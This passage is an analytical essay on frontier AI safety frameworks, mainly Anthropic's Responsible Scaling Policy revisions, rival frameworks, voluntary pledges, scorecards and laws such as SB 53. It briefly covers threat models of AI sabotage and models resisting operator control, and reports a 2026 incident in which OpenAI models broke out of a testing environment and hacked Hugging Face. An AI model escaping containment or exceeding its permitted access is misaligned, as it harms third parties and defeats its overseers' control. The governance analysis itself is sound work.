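Without such a list, outsiders would probably learn of an overruled objection only from an employee, and until recently employees took a large risk by speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars, unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the story appeared.

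A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some of these employees. Large frontier developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and must provide an anonymous way to report it inside the company. The company must update the person monthly on its response and tell its directors about such reports at least every three months. But the law's main protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and notices a problem may have to rely on other whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law.

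## What do frontier safety frameworks require, and how have they been revised?

Frontier safety frameworks are written policies that executives at frontier developers are supposed to follow when they approve a new model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By early 2026, another 11 companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as an epidemic started on purpose. Companies mostly leave problems like bias and lost jobs to other policies.

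### From a threat to a release decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, deals with chemical and biological weapons roughly like this:

1. **Threat model.** Someone without specialist training uses a model to make and release a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
2. **Capability threshold.** The model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to do this.
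3. **Test.** The company, sometimes with outside experts, gathers evidence of what the model can do. The policy doesn't fix the tests in advance.
4. **Safeguard.** Filters called classifiers block dangerous requests and answers, and only trusted users get exemptions. The company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways to trick a model past its safeguards. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.
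5. **Decision.** Staff describe the remaining danger in a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.

The third step has caused the most trouble. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

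Anthropic turned on the safeguards in May 2025 without knowing whether its model had crossed the threshold. This caution was practical because the filters already existed and the company could still sell the model. The same uncertainty is much harder to handle when a safeguard would take years to build.

### The frameworks on the four dimensions

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework that September. Developers revise these documents often, so a comparison applies only to the versions it covers.

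All three companies put most of their effort into anticipation. Anthropic's policy covers four dangers: amateurs with familiar weapons, well-funded teams with new weapons, AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to sabotage alone. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind covers similar dangers and adds models that manipulate people or resist their operators' control.

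Which dangers a framework covers depends partly on the company's preferences. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons in version 3.0 without giving a reason, as Williams and Freund point out. Under RI, companies would also try to anticipate slower harms, such as the effects on a town when its call centre closes. Anthropic leaves these out of its policy, writing that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns".

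Anthropic goes furthest on reflexivity. It promises to "acknowledge when we view certain models as posing significant risks in absolute terms" and to review its earlier decisions in later reports. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that challenges staff's assessments, and Google DeepMind describes its work on misaligned models as exploratory. But OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger include being able to measure it. This requirement is sensible for setting thresholds, but it means that the available tests help determine which dangers OpenAI tracks. OpenAI puts some of the dangers that don't meet its criteria on a separate list for further research.

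Anthropic also comes closer than might be expected to asking about purpose. It must explain in its risk reports whether the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". If it argues for going ahead because rivals are creating the danger anyway, it must also discuss "the benefits, if any," of advancing the frontier. A university ethics committee would not have asked the SPICE team such difficult questions. But the company answers these questions itself, and its leaders gave their main answer long ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" as one he faced before founding Anthropic.

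The frameworks are much weaker on inclusion. Anthropic wants outside reviewers who are "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested", and it shares its reports with trustees and employees. The August report has a section for Claude's own review of the risk assessment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also provide for advice from outside experts. But none of the three companies gives the public a part in deciding how much danger is acceptable.

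This can reasonably be defended, since most people can't judge whether a model would help someone grow a virus. But they can say how much extra epidemic risk they would accept in return for faster medical research. Participants in the SPICE discussions were able to answer a similar question about the stratosphere.

The companies differ most on responsiveness. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified them. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before it releases a model that has crossed a threshold. Anthropic once appeared to promise the most, but its wording is now the weakest of the three. It says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or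 deployment" to make its models safer.

### Three years of revisions

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with levels of safeguards that the company had to reach before going further |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a reasoned case; tested every six months instead of three; added a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added one for helping states' weapons programmes |
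| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring protection from sophisticated insiders at the third safety level |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment; added roadmaps, risk reports and external review |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold; stated that the company may still pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
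| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; cut the number of staff entitled to the full risk report; required the company to disclose redactions |

The biggest change came in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards fell behind, the company would have to stop.

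Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Some of the more demanding safeguards moved to the second list, including security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model's weights.

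Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had. They also found that the old promise had always been conditional. A footnote in the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could relax if others were careless, but it now starts with weaker ones and will add to them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

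The later revisions are smaller, and they tighten some requirements and loosen others. Version 3.0 set a threshold for models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams to make weapons with effects far worse than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the threshold has been easier to reach in one respect, because the weapon only has to be about as bad as COVID-19, and harder in another, because the model must be able to replace a world-class specialist. Version 3.0 also required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each risk report. By version 3.4, the company only had to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", and it had to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance.

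### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing while others continued could make the world more dangerous, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic also found the higher safety levels unrealistic. The research organisation RAND says the top level of its five-level scale for protecting model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models crossed its thresholds, but the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade them, and Anthropic says politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. European research policy made the same shift after the Draghi report.

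Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, gives a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought the company might well cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required protections by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

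This argument about the pressure is convincing, but it applies to any stage gate where the people who want to pass also judge whether they have passed. An organisation can respond by removing the penalty or by having someone else judge. EPSRC gave the judgement to an independent panel, while Anthropic removed the penalty and added some outside review. Anthropic's policy now requires outside review when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

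The argument about rivals is stronger, since a pause by one company could easily achieve nothing. Still, Anthropic gave up the promise before anyone had tested it. A company that stopped its main product because of a danger it had found would have given governments much better evidence of its sincerity than another report. Nobody has tested Karnofsky's view that a pause in today's conditions would look like a false alarm, though he may be right.

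### What GovAI and the critics made of it

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later came to accept it. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and stopped, but then it would have lost its position. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but then it would have been tempted to play down the extra risk from its models. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and offer something else.

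But they have serious reservations. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits the danger will cause less outcry than a broken promise. Other developers might drop their own promises without publishing similar reports. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest some extra promises that would burden the company little, such as a minimum number of staff for the safety goals, or board approval before it releases a very capable model.

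They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more of this. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent evaluators and a regulator "with teeth". In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development.

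The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he reads the new policy as containing "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. The industry-wide recommendations mostly ask a developer for a strong argument that its model is safe, and the developer would decide what counts as one. Mowshowitz accepts that nobody knows yet where all the limits should be, but he thinks it's a bad sign if a company can't name any.

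That is too harsh on the existing safeguards, since Anthropic has promised to keep its weapons filters at least as strong as they were. But he is largely right about dangers that haven't arrived yet. The policy requires the company to investigate, report and explain, and the company could do all of this diligently and still release a model it considers dangerous.

### What developers promise about their rivals

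Anthropic's competitors also reserved the option to relax their commitments. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its adoption of the framework it had published might depend on whether others adopted similar measures.

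Each of these clauses is reasonable on its own, but together they allow a single careless developer to lower the standard for everyone, since each company can justify lowering its own by pointing to the last one that did. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is useful because outsiders would at least know about it.

Version 3.4 has three clauses about competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can show that the risk is contained.
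- If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor finds a much better safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match the improvement, but won't necessarily delay.

The third clause could raise standards in the same way that the other companies' clauses could lower them. The first two do commit Anthropic to delay, but their conditions will rarely hold. Anthropic would have to know what its rivals are about to build or how well they protect it, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack this information. In the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careful and others aren't, neither clause requires a delay.

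### The first goals and reports

Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals that it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". The pressure to meet them comes mainly from inside the company. Karnofsky expects that a missed goal will embarrass Anthropic, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews.

On 2 April, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and writing an internal report on how long to keep users' data for safety purposes. Anthropic promised that within six weeks of finishing the report it would either publish a follow-up goal on data or say that it would not publish one. On 5 May, within that period, Anthropic removed the data item from the roadmap.

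Launching a project and writing a report don't show that anyone is safer. A better third goal was for Anthropic's own team to find at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty scheme, which pays people for finding weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this on 6 October with an automated system, almost three months early. The company assessed its own result, but it had set the standard in advance and the outsiders had good reason to compete.

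The October roadmap also added a goal of proposing policies on the speed of AI research, on top of rules for releasing particular models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The risk reports have already revealed some embarrassing facts. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that for 11 months the weapons filters had not covered Anthropic's contractors, and that the company had to downgrade a conclusion from its February report. The policy requires each report to discuss cases where the safeguards differed from the company's earlier description. Few companies would volunteer this information, so the disclosure looks like an effect of the requirement.

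### Crossing the threshold

One example of the revisions is the AI research threshold, which Anthropic considers met if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, they make a ninefold improvement per year. Two such years give 9 × 9, so a company would need an 81-fold improvement in a single year to double the pace.

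In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

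On 10 November Anthropic said that it had. It based the decision on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. This gives Karnofsky's argument some support, because once the declaration no longer triggered a pause, the company made it fairly readily and on the basis of a forecast.

The law may also partly explain why Anthropic made the statement. The statement appeared in Anthropic's share offering documents, and a company can face serious penalties for misleading investors there. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

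At this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to record and monitor all important AI development inside the company, carry out ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly and publish its findings for external review. The industry-wide list is much more demanding and includes making a strong argument that not even a government could cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. In its filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications".

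On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier. In one essay, Amodei presents Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

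So the company has held back its products while continuing its research. That is a real sacrifice, and it reduces the risk that customers will misuse a new model. It does less about the danger behind the AI research threshold, which comes from models that speed up work inside the company, as they can do without a public release.

### Responsiveness or erosion?

Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening of a safety policy as dishonourable, and wants them to judge each change on its merits. RI's advocates should sympathise, because they have spent years asking organisations to change course when they learn something new. But a company can describe any loosening as learning. For example, in 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline, and its solution included extending the deadline to six months.

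One way to tell whether a policy revision is responsiveness or erosion is to apply both the old and new policies to a real model. If the new policy allows something the old one forbade, the change is responsiveness if the company had learned something about the danger or about which safeguards work, and erosion if it had learned that the safeguard was expensive or that competitors wouldn't match it. Erosion may still be the right decision, but the policy then protects people less than before.

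| Change | What it newly allows | Main reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less frequent tests (2024) | Longer gaps between tests | Haste made the tests worse | Mostly responsiveness |
| No protection from sophisticated insiders (May 2025) | Meeting the security standard without it | Jailbreaks are a likelier route to mass misuse than theft | Unclear |
| No pause commitment (February 2026) | Going ahead without adequate safeguards | Competitors may not stop | Erosion |
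| Narrower AI research threshold (July 2026) | Not declaring it when AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere | The danger is progress that keeps accelerating | Mostly responsiveness |

The insider case is difficult because Anthropic's reason for the change concerned the danger itself, but the company made the change in the same month that it had to meet the standard. Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered insiders, and that protecting against them in the time available would have been unrealistic. Anthropic may be telling the truth, but it can't expect much trust given the timing.

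The test is weaker because the company writes the reasons. It would work better if each risk report included a page on what the previous major version of the policy would have required. In November 2026, Anthropic could have used that page to address Karnofsky's statement that crossing the upper AI research threshold under the old policy would have meant a unilateral pause or slowdown. It could have replied that the old threshold concerned what an actual model could do, and that Mythos 5.2 lacked the ability, or it could have used the escape clause. Either answer would have shown readers how much the rewrite changed.

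### Is safety engineering a better comparison?

An engineer might object that responsible innovation (RI) is the wrong comparison for these frameworks. RI came from public dialogue and the ethics of science, and it involved asking people to reflect. The frameworks look more like the rules for boilers or nuclear power stations, under which engineers list the ways a system can fail, set limits and test against them. According to Anthropic's changelog, safety cases inspired parts of the 2024 version of its framework, and Google DeepMind requires them by name. Engineers can also test whether a filter blocks a dangerous request. On this view, we can learn very little about the frameworks from a decade of vague paragraphs in grant applications.

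The objection is partly right. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models resist certain jailbreaks much better than they would have without the policy. Researchers developed new filters largely because the policy required them, and people in many departments had to fit them into products, keep their costs down and deal with annoyed customers. If he is right, this is a bigger product change than almost anything the RI requirements produced. It also fits the RI record on open science, which outlasted the other European keys because reviewers could check it. Filters are easy to check too.

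But the comparison with engineering works less well for the most serious dangers. The boiler code gave inspectors definite limits to check. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's threshold is double the normal pace of progress, and one of OpenAI's definitions of the "Critical" level is five times the 2024 pace. Neither number comes from a history of accidents. Anthropic has defined its threshold in three different ways since February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

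The policy has also moved away from engineering-style requirements. Early versions listed specific controls for each safety level. Version 3.0 calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and asks for strong arguments instead. This may be wise when nobody knows which controls will work, but an argument is much more like an impact statement than an engineering measurement, because its value depends on who reads it.

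In the industries where safety cases come from, a regulator usually reads them. The operator of a nuclear power station writes the case, and the regulator can refuse permission to run the station. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer judge the risk report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

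The better comparison therefore depends on the part of the framework. The history of engineering standards is a good guide to filters, bug bounties and other measures that people can test repeatedly. But when a company decides whether to hold back a model, it has to weigh an uncertain danger against its own plans, and the people who judge the danger also answer for the business. Research funders and ordinary companies have much more experience with such decisions.

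## Have AI developers kept their commitments, and does outside checking help?

Outsiders need a way to tell whether an AI company keeps its commitments when the people who judge a model's dangers are also responsible for the business. Several groups have tried to check this by scoring developers against promises the companies made to governments. California and the European Union have since turned some of those promises into legal duties.

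### Pledges to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect model weights and study the risks to society.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had taken the step.

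OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%, but it varied a lot by topic:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
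| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives 17% for the last topic. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which gets full marks in the detailed table but zero in the summary.

The highest score, for marking audio and images, is also the most misleading, because many companies that made neither got full credit. (The eight that did make them still averaged 84%.) All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum to share information, since they all belonged to the same government consortium. They all got another for describing what their models can do, which any company selling models has to do anyway. A company that made only text models could therefore get six of the 30 points, or 20%, with hardly any effort, and still score higher than Apple.

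The low scores, by contrast, may understate what companies do. A company has good reasons not to publish how it guards its model weights, so a zero could mean that it neglected security or only that it kept its measures private.

The scores don't show what the pledges changed. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House pledges attracted the more careful companies, whereas Responsible Care attracted the dirtier ones, but the pledges may not have made any company more careful. Wang and colleagues want companies to report after six months what they have done about each commitment, partly to show whether it changed their behavior.

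### Frameworks promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also said they would not develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. A few more companies joined later.

The frameworks were due in February 2025. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, graded the 16 original signatories at the deadline and gave none higher than a B- and six an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. By the end of that year, 12 companies had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had promised a framework but not produced one, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. It also lists two, IBM and Samsung, that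 had published something narrower.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by adopting the best existing practice from the 12 frameworks on each criterion.

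The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. But some gaps are hard to excuse. Almost no framework described a way to look for dangers nobody had thought of yet, and seven of the 12 did not mention internal audit. The scores predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the wording of the frameworks. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, mainly because its promises were more explicit. Another ranking, which also counted published research and reports on models, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

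They also describe how Elon Musk's company xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. A draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after the model, omitted the thresholds.

SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework, and G42 came third. The researchers disclose this help and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

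### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, is broader. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety incidents, military work and the results of outside tests. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Two Chinese companies each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

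The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It also sent every company a survey, and the five that answered took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have earned them better grades. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and so is endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. A company can therefore improve its grade a little by cooperating with the institute or agreeing with it, though the exact amount is unknown because the experts chose their own weights.

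The index is more useful for following a company over time. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Anyone can check this without inside information by comparing the old text with the new one. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the results as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had anything durable to replace it.

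### A good score without a changed decision

A company could rank near the top in all these exercises without ever having delayed or redesigned a model. It could publish a clearly worded framework with thresholds so high that none of its models would cross them for years, appoint a senior risk officer, join a forum, answer the survey and hire an auditor who doesn't know much about AI. Stelling and colleagues admit that their method can't detect a badly placed threshold or a weak auditor.

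The scores mostly measure disclosure. A company that held back a dangerous model for six months would get no credit unless it said so publicly. Similarly, the keyword searches of grant proposals measured what applicants thought the funder wanted to read.

Outside scorecards are still useful. A missing framework or model report is easy to spot and hard for a company to excuse, and without scorecards few people would have noticed that six companies had not done what they promised in Seoul. But scorers can't demand documents, question engineers or fine anyone.

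### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a way to spare smaller companies. Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the company must explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its unreleased model weights and responds to serious incidents. It must update the framework at least once a year and publish a report on each new model. Smaller frontier developers must also publish these reports. The statute defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings'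 *What is California's AI safety law?*

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two:

| | Vetoed bill (SB 1047) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

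Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with the law. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria and covers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

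That list seems to have had an effect, at least on written policy. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its first framework, but its second, published for regulators in May 2026, included harmful manipulation as one of four categories.

The penalties differ greatly. From August 2026, the AI Act as adopted lets the European Commission fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Californians can read the frameworks, however, while the public in Europe may see only a summary. A regulator can spot problems that outsiders would miss, but if it doesn't act on them, outsiders may never find out.

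### The first year of SB 53

The idea behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after his veto. Under this approach, which the report calls "trust but verify", companies would publish what they do about risks, and outside evaluators, whistleblowers and accident reports would help the state check their claims.

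*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, reviews the law a year after it passed. The report calls the law a "critical first step" and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But much of the verification has yet to happen. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. It also needs more people who can evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents.

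The report is well informed but not entirely independent. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, also led the 2025 report and has since joined Anthropic. Another co-writer now works for the state's emergency services office.

In response to the law, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a new framework for regulators and kept the old one. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than its new framework because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive. The companies may have separate documents simply because regulators want information in a particular form. But having one document for outsiders and another for daily decisions is also consistent with decoupling.

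Because a company can break only the rules it has written, the law may encourage its lawyers to keep the legal version of its commitments short and vague.

OpenAI may have broken a commitment in its new framework to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of the four dangers. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had published no tiers for its three major releases since adopting the framework, including GPT-6 Astra. The group counts at least three violations, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied.

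OpenAI published assessments of these models under its older framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but outsiders can't check that. Three violations would cost it at most $3 million.

Still, an outside group found the alleged breach by comparing OpenAI's public documents, which it could not have done if the law had let the company keep its framework private.

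### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. They hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said Newsom should have signed the earlier version.

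This gap is serious because the state passed the law partly to gather evidence about dangerous AI, and the best-known example was not dangerous enough to count under it. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in mid-November. Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new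 lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also concerns deceptive claims about safety.

No court has ruled on these allegations. A lawsuit can add evidence that a scorecard lacks, because a subpoena can reach emails and test records that no company would put in a survey. Public nuisance and deception claims also long predate SB 53, so a developer can face legal claims over its safety promises even where the AI law is weak.

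But the investigation came only after the accident. The *New York Times* reported that staff had raised security concerns months before the hack, and that OpenAI's executives had pressed for faster testing. An outside inspector with access to those emails might have acted sooner.

The clearest case of an outsider stopping a frontier model had little to do with safety frameworks. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The government evidently has the power to stop a release, but it had not said in advance what would make it do so, so even a careful developer has to guess.

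Giving outside reviewers access can also help, even when they have no power to punish. METR saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, so its review gave readers an informed second opinion. Nobody can tell how much that review contributed to Anthropic's later decision to declare the AI research threshold crossed.

### New pledges in 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in late September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump. They promised to monitor their models, give oversight staff enough authority, bring in independent assessors and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced no means of enforcing it.

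*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to. By 31 December, each company should have set up a safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

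It is slightly odd that the auditors are in place a month before the standards. A good auditor could use that month to improve the standards, but the company writes them and can choose an auditor who will accept whatever it writes.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

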